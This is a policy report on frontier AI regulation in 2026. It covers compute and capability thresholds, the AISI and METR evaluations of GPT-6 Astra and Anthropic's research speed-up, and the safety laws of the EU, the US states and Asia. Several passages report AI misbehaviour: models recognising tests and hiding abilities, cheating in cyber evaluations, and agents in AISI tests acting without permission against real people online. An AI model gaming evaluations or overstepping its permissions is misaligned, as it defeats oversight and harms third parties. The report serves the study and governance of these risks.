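Developers seldom publish how much computation they use for training, so counts of models above a given threshold rely on outside estimates, which conflict. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026), a second-hand summary of figures from the research group Epoch AI, reported more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in May 2026. An earlier Tech Jacks Solutions summary (2026) gave 12 for April, with 80 projected by 2028. The number can hardly have more than doubled in a month, so the two summaries probably count different things. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of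 models would exceed the threshold in the coming months.

Neither summary gives the number of models above 10^26, but there must be fewer of them. The revenue test further limits the heavier duties to companies on the scale of Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The number of models above any fixed threshold for training computation will rise quickly. If training computation doubles every 5.2 months, according to the April summary, it grows tenfold in about 17 months. A threshold that only the leading models exceed today would then cover many of the models behind them within two or three years.

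Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the figure itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every amendment made in July, still shows the threshold as 10^25.

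### The lines in treaty proposals

Most treaty proposals would regulate smaller models than these laws do. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some proposals would also prohibit training above a second threshold, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several of these. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model would need a licence or monitoring under Aguirre's proposal, which prohibits training only above 10^27. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, with a limit of 10^25, and Scher and colleagues, with a limit of 10^24, would both prohibit it.

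Some proposals also limit the speed of a computing facility. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would require a licence for any data centre above 10^17 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100 H100 chips. A regulator could apply this rule without knowing what the chips were doing, but it would also cover many data centres that never train a frontier model.

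### Why computation is losing force

Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold, just as they would weaken inspections of data centres. If they cut the compute needed tenfold every two years, a developer could soon match the example model with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the EU's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, who concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

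The case for raising the EU's threshold depends on which models the threshold is meant to cover. A threshold for whichever models lead the field should rise as training runs grow, but one for any model that could help someone make a weapon should fall as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act is closer to the first aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. An international standard against severe harm would be closer to the second, so it could not simply adopt the EU's number and raise it.

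Thresholds based on training computation also miss computation used after training. A model can now work through a problem at length, or make many attempts and choose the best. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the example model takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. A hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each take 10,000 times as much in total and may solve a far harder problem, yet the model's training total stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example, with illustrative numbers, of an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or samples repeatedly. The paper also finds that none of the existing threshold regimes attaches duties to this kind of computation.

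A law could add the computation a model uses to answer users to the total, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends for any measure of performance. But the developer can't know before release how much computation each user will need, and with an open-weight model it may never find out. A rule could instead require testers to let a model use plenty of computation for thinking, which would address the problem in the evaluation rather than in the scope threshold.

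Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one, lowers the compute count even under a careful accounting rule. Suppose the example model writes 5 trillion tokens of private training text for a model with 30 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the smaller model takes 9 × 10^23, for a total of 4.9 × 10^24. This is about half the EU's threshold because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. The smaller model will not match the larger one in everything, but it may keep the one dangerous skill that worries a regulator.

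Long reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because the EU and California both count the computation it uses, but the total is hard to estimate. In this method, a model attempts tasks many times and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Many attempts never update the model directly, so the simple formula can understate the total. Developers can also continue training for months, which makes an estimate from before training less reliable, and a model may cross the threshold after release. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that the method needs less communication between chips than pre-training does. A developer could therefore spread the work over several sites, where inspectors might not recognise it as one run.

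Some evasions are easier to prevent. A developer might build on existing weights to make its own training run look small, but the EU's guidelines require it to add the computation used to produce those weights. This works as long as someone knows how much was used.

### What could replace it

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department must favour tests that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are useful for comparing the alternatives, as is whether two countries applying the same test would get the same answer.

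| Measure | Cost of applying it | How a developer could avoid it | Would two countries agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Low | Distil a larger model; spend more computation on answers | Mostly, with shared counting rules |
| Measured capability | High | Hide abilities during tests | Only with the same tests and the same effort |
| Number of users | Low for online services | Release the weights; use the model internally | Only with a shared definition of a user |
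| Developer's revenue | Very low | Stay unprofitable or unsold; move work to a separate company | Fairly well, after currency conversion |
| Research spending | Moderate | Reclassify costs; share them with partners | Poorly, because wages and accounting rules differ |

Measured capability is the criterion closest to what regulators care about. It would cover an efficient small model and exempt a large, mediocre one. But testing is expensive, the results come late, and recent models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently. Predicting the results does not solve these problems. The campaign group PauseAI would cover models expected to exceed GPT-4, but concedes that such a rule may be hard to enforce. The Commission has so far declined to list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, saying only that it may use benchmarks in future.

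The number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow with a model's audience, such as bad medical advice, but a poor one for rare catastrophes, which a single user can be enough to cause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no users outside OpenAI.

Revenue is easy to audit, and a company knows last year's figure before it starts training. But regulators can learn little about a particular model from its developer's revenue, and a supermarket chain with a small chatbot would meet a revenue threshold. Revenue is therefore better for deciding which companies can afford demanding requirements than for deciding which models are dangerous.

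A threshold based on research spending would cover investor-funded laboratories that a revenue threshold misses, as well as experiments that computation rules leave out. But spending is hard to compare across countries. A team in a country with low salaries could do the same work for much less, and a state laboratory might not publish accounts. New York's abandoned test, which counted only spending on computation, would have avoided the wage problem but not differences in chip prices. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, training the example model would cost about $40 million, well under New York's $100 million threshold.

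A combination of measures works better than any single one. A computation threshold can require developers to give notice before training, test results can then determine whether stronger duties apply, and a revenue threshold can spare small firms the most expensive paperwork. The EU already has the first two in outline. It presumes that models above a computation threshold are covered, lets developers rebut that presumption, and can designate smaller models. The power to designate matters most as computation becomes a less reliable guide to capability, and it would be the hardest part to copy internationally. Governments can agree on a number in advance, but covering a capable model below the threshold would require them to accept someone's judgement about a particular company's product.

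## What level of danger would trigger stronger safeguards or a halt?

Regulators can use training computation to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide what should happen to them. Developers decide that with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. Companies set the thresholds that matter most today, and governments have not agreed on any international ones.

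### From Seoul to the company frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish their thresholds in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. Each company could set its thresholds as a level of ability, an estimate of risk, or a judgement that also took account of safeguards. The only requirement for a threshold was that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed it, and the text did not specify who would make that assessment.

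The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind consist of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company will protect it in a certain way. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a common one for cyberattacks. If a model lets people with little technical skill mount attacks they otherwise couldn't, the company must make it refuse such requests and guard its weights against theft. A model that could automate AI research might call for security strong enough to keep out a state's spies.

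The companies revise these documents often. The table gives the main thresholds from their 2025 versions, except for Anthropic's AI research threshold, which is the one it applied in 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower line: significant help for people with basic technical training. Higher line: substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme | High: help that lets a novice make a known threat. Critical: help that lets an expert make a dangerous new one, or the whole process without a human | Enough help for people with low or medium resources to add harm on a severe scale |
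| Cyberattack | No formal line | High: automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone, or working exploits for many critical systems | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | AI progress at twice its earlier pace, observed or expected | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or a superhuman AI researcher | Lower line: AI progress well above its historical rate. Higher line: full automation of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

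Under OpenAI's framework, a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model also needs them during development, and in the 2025 version OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. Google DeepMind matches its protections against model theft to the level a model reaches. Before a wide release, it reviews a written case that the risk is acceptable.

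Anthropic's earlier policy went furthest towards a halt by committing the company to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up most of that promise, arguing that a pause by one developer would do little if the others carried on. It now relies more on regular public risk reports. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. These escape clauses are the best argument for a common standard, because a company that would honour a halt if its rivals did the same cannot arrange that alone.

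Developers' thresholds differ more than they appear to. If a laboratory found that AI had doubled its rate of progress, it would have reached Anthropic's threshold but fallen well short of OpenAI's speed test for "Critical", which requires a fivefold gain. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a doubling counts as "substantial". An international standard that required every developer to respect its own thresholds would therefore lead to three different results from the same finding.

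### A cyber threshold, from threat model to decision

A threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and how a model would help. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks describes a model that can work out how to carry out an attack when given only a target and a goal, without a skilled operator. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High".

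The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then provided the most demanding public test of that judgement. It built Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's earlier ranges did have a planted way in.

The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management, and research and development. The model started on one attacking machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. AISI told it only its objective, which was to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. This would give the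 model control of those systems.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve runs succeeded, which is a strong result despite the small sample. If the true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect score would occur less than one time in twenty.

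The rating depends as much on how the models succeeded as on the fact that they did. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The "Critical" definition requires novel strategies, a hardened target and only a high-level goal, and the runs offer some evidence for all three. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models.

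The weakest point is whether Zero Energy counts as a hardened target. A fault in the range's router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it worked poorly in the simulation. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards as well, so the runs measured the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get them to do.

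On the other hand, the test may understate what the models can do. Zorz notes AISI's view that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. The range did not test the other half of OpenAI's definition, which concerns exploits for many real critical systems, but meeting either half is enough for the rating. On balance, the evidence supports treating the models as "Critical", though whether they meet the definition is open to serious argument over the word "hardened".

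The rating led to more safeguards but not to a lasting halt. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applied stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considered risky. OpenAI judged these new safeguards good enough and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with the "Critical" rating, although a reader of the 2025 framework might have expected the highest category to rule out use outside the company. AISI had tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November but published its results only in December, so the public learned of the strongest independent evidence about two weeks after the launch.

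### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to test because a cyber range can't measure how fast a company is improving its models. The evidence comes from the company's own records, and Anthropic's account of that evidence changed over the year.

In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that a survey of how staff used the models had a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough.

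In its next public report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The confidential version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic suspected the true figure was lower but thought it could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

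METR then made its own estimate, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 until then. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

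A threshold of two lies well inside that interval, so the data can't show whether the company has yet to reach the threshold or passed it some time ago. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. METR took a sensible position in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

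On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. Counting expected speed-ups makes the threshold more useful as an early warning, but it also means a less candid company could avoid meeting it by forecasting slower progress.

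Outsiders can check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is fair, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the risk that the threshold is meant to control. But a foreign government would have to take both Anthropic's conclusion and METR's largely on trust, unless it had a right to see the evidence in confidence.

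### Probability times harm

Other dangerous industries use risk thresholds, which are based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, rather than on what a machine can do. Aviation regulators require that a failure able to destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion per hour of flight. Nuclear regulators limit the yearly chance of severe core damage.

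The attraction for AI is that people care about harm, and ability is only one cause of it. A model that could help make a pathogen is much less dangerous behind good safeguards, or in a world with good vaccines. A simple formula shows what a regulator would need to know:

added deaths per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Here N is the number of people who attempt an attack in a year, p₀ is each person's chance of success without the model, p₁ is the chance with it, and H is the number of deaths from a successful attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people try, the model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The model then adds 100 × 0.00009 × 100,000 = 900 expected deaths a year.

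Nobody knows any of these numbers well. If N, H and the rise in the chance of success could each be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anything from about 33 to about 24,000 deaths. The low end might be tolerable for a technology that also helps to cure disease, but the high end plainly would not be.

Engineers can narrow such ranges using failure records for parts, but language models have no such records. Human attackers also change their methods when a defence works. Direct testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but showing that the rate is low takes many runs. If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. The median Zero Energy run cost $168, so that many runs would cost about $5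 million, and the result would apply to only one model on one network.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, estimate the level of capability at which a model would reach that limit, and use that level as the threshold for its day-to-day decisions. The estimates would still be rough, but the company would have to state how many deaths, at what probability, it was prepared to accept. None of the definitions in the table requires this. Governments also have a stronger claim to set that figure than to decide the other parts, because most of the people who would bear the risk are not the company's customers.

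### Red lines

Some campaigners want limits that no safeguard or benefit could override. Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. Its more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and on how to enforce the agreement. Their examples included control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that can copy themselves without human permission. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

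A red line on a use is easier to write than a red line on an ability. States don't need to measure a model's capabilities to promise that they won't let AI launch nuclear weapons. A red line on an ability, such as a model copying itself to another machine, has the same problems as a capability threshold, because someone has to test whether the model can do it and decide under what conditions the test should count.

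Absolute limits have a practical advantage over the companies' frameworks, which leave room to argue that new safeguards are sufficient or that a rival has already taken the same risk. A true prohibition removes both arguments. But a badly placed limit would be very hard to change. In early 2026, a model that could break into a hardened network unaided would have seemed a remote prospect. By December, a ban on such models would have outlawed two that defenders could use to find weaknesses in their own systems. Absolute limits therefore suit the few cases where almost nobody can name a legitimate purpose, and other dangers need thresholds that can be revised.

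### Can a test carry legal weight?

Once a law attaches duties to a threshold, a test result can block a developer's product or leave the public exposed. Test results are more informative when a model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had poor tools or too little time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this point by treating evaluations as a way to set lower bounds on ability. The paper adds that risks from human misuse may be easier to evaluate than risks from a misaligned model acting alone, where evaluation may prove intractable.

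A claim that a model is safe because it failed a test of dangerous capabilities depends on assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and defend these assumptions. A developer would have to show that it had considered all the important threats, that the test tasks are good proxies for the real danger, and that the testers had brought out the model's full ability. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. Requiring developers to state them would still help, because a regulator could see which ones a safety claim depends on.

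Models can also recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Shown one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then. A model that recognises a test may hide an ability and score too low. Cheating can make a score too high, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Because the final score could be wrong in either direction, a legal test would need someone to examine what the model did during the evaluation.

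Two competent testers can also reach different results on the same models. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, which looks like a sudden jump. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on a different set of problems, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large but not sudden rise, from 34 out of 226 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol to 86 (38%) for GPT-6 Astra. Both results can be right, because Zero Energy has one goal that a model either reaches or misses, while the other test adds up many separate problems. A law that used Zero Energy would put the two models in different classes, while a law that used the other test would have to set a passing score within a gradual range.

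The international network of institutes has tried to reduce such differences by testing together. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes its third joint exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led work on cyberattacks. The members focused on how to run the tests rather than on ranking the models, because methods for testing agents were still immature. They were right to work on methods first, but as a result the exercise produced lessons for testers and no score that a treaty could use.

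Test results also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models solved it on their first try. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once every new model passes a test, regulators can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned more generally that existing benchmarks for dangerous abilities are inadequate and that evaluation is not mature enough for what governments expect it to do.

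A legal duty to test would have to allow for the harm that testing itself can do. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun to monitor runs as they happened and reconsidered the design of its tests, and it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the law had forbidden release without those tests, the pause would have delayed every affected model by about two months. Allowing release anyway would have meant suspending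 the threshold just when the evidence of danger was growing.

AISI also tests models only when companies invite it to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help developers agree on good practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not ask for binding rules. It also notes that some risks now appear during development, before a threshold for release might apply.

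Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability should be enough to trigger stronger legal duties, even if the test was imperfect, because better test conditions would seldom make the ability disappear. Zero Energy is a partial exception because its faulty router helped the attacker, and a developer should be able to ask for a repeat under corrected conditions. A failure to find the ability should exempt a model only for a limited time, and only if the testers made a serious effort and recorded their methods. OpenAI's willingness to act when it "cannot rule out" a level is already close to this rule, though OpenAI is free to abandon it.

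Even a perfect test would not settle what to do next. On 30 November, Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from AISI dated the day before. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI concluded that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control them, though it remains "highly uncertain" about this. News reports also attributed to AISI the remark that AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer", but in the transcript those words are Burnham's.

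The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage of the letter, in which AISI writes that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Most of the companies' thresholds trigger stronger safeguards, which assumes that adequate safeguards will exist when they are needed. If AISI is right, a future model could cross a threshold and remain unsafe even after its developer applied every available safeguard. A standard would then need to state in advance that the developer must stop, which is where the companies' present frameworks are weakest.

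## What do existing laws require of developers, and do they agree?

Safety frameworks began as company promises. The European Union and California have since made them a legal duty for the largest developers, New York will do so in January 2027, and South Korea and China have their own safety duties. These laws agree fairly well on what a developer should do before it releases a model. They differ much more on which accidents it must report, how soon it must report them, and how much it is fined if it doesn't.

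### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four main duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The developer must also protect the model and its hardware against intruders, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

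Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The maximum fine for general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's better-known maximum of 7% applies to prohibited uses of AI.

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that don't sign must show this another way. Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory must write a safety framework and, before releasing a model, send the AI Office a report justifying the release. The signatory must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks,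 loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people.

The signatory must also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the signatory searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do this work, but a developer in a hurry might not search thoroughly. The Code's security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

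The Act exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, but only until the model poses systemic risk. An open-weight developer then has the same duties as OpenAI or Google. It has to deal with the risks before publication, since it cannot recall the weights afterwards.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer chooses the thresholds, so it complies if it keeps even modest promises and breaks the law if it falls short of ambitious ones. The main check on weak promises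 is publication, which lets outsiders compare what developers have promised.

Before each release, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require it to use any. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what it publishes if it explains the removal and keeps the full text for five years.

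That last provision gives the company a lot of discretion. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) criticizes a plan for federal law that OpenAI published in June, objecting that a laboratory would write the framework and the report and decide what to withhold. The objection also applies to California's law. Khan proposes that the laboratory file a complete version with a regulator, who could then check whether the public version was fair.

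The case for California's approach is that lawmakers do not yet know enough to prescribe safeguards. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), presents the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasons for it, and public bodies check what they can. This is a sensible way to begin, but it depends on the state having staff who can tell a good risk assessment from a poor one. Ziosi and colleagues advise California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

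New York's law ended up nearly the same as California's. The March amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), much of the new language on frameworks and release reports comes from California. The differences are mostly administrative. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must register with that office and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more. A developer that does not register can owe $1,000 a day.

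In both California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. Both laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large developers, so one below the revenue threshold would not be fined under these provisions for failing to report.

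Illinois now has its own law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states together because their laws all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The developer of a system above a computation threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also run a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and give the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies need a representative in the country. These duties resemble Europe's, but the maximum fine is far lower, at 30 million won (about $20,000). The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

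China's rules instead apply when a company offers generative AI to the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which in practice happens before public launch. The assessment deals largely with what content the service is allowed to generate. The measures do not cover a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous system without having to file until it planned to release the system to the public there.

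A Chinese national framework for AI safety governance, revised by standards and cybersecurity bodies in September 2025, discusses catastrophic risks that also concern other countries, such as loss of control over AI and AI help with weapons. The framework is guidance and is not binding. The filing rule is binding and lets the state keep a service off the market, but the state does not yet use it mainly for the dangers that an international safety standard would address.

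| | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety document | Framework and a report on each model, sent to the AI Office | Published framework and release reports | As in California | Results of risk management, sent to the ministry | Security assessment and filing |
| Outside evaluation | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Developer must describe any it uses | As in California | No general requirement | The authorities review the filing |
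| Protection of weights | Required | Developer must describe its practices and follow them | As in California | No specific rule on weights | General cybersecurity law |
| Internal use | Partly covered | Covered, with regular summaries to the state | As in California | No separate reports | Outside the filing rule |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | No | No | Ministry can order a company to end a violation | Yes, for public services |
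| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won | Depends on the law the company broke |

### Washington's voluntary system

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order in early June setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. On 29 September, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord, which at first contained no dates.

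On 3 December, Trump's AI task force announced the first deadlines under an accord with technology companies. Each company has until the end of December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Standards for controlling models and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls the accord nonbinding, and Faisal notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

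Regular outside audits, if they happen, would go further than California's law. Their value depends on who chooses and pays the auditors. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare evaluators who depend on industry money with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They propose that the money for writing safety specifications come entirely from outside the industry, but would let companies fund shared testing equipment.

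It is also unclear how voluntary the federal system is. After the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, companies may not feel free to refuse a review. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Under a statute, developers would at least know what the test was and be able to challenge the result.

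Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act was one of three serious proposals before Congress in early December. The others were Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

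FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. FRONTIER and MONITOR would both leave testing to independent organisations. SAFE AI would instead put government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, even internal, and would require models to meet government-written standards. It would also let CAISI, the federal centre that tests advanced models, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

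SAFE AI addresses the events of 2026 most directly, because it would cover models before their release and the speed-up in AI research that Anthropic and METR have tried to measure. Its timetable is a weakness, because although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. The bill has one Republican backer and will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

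None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a large change from the summer. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June, would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. The first version of FRONTIER, in July, was meant to set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Khan explains that this approach could leave developers without working rules for a time, because Congress can displace state law in a day but federal evaluators would need years to develop methods for measuring loss of control or self-improvement.

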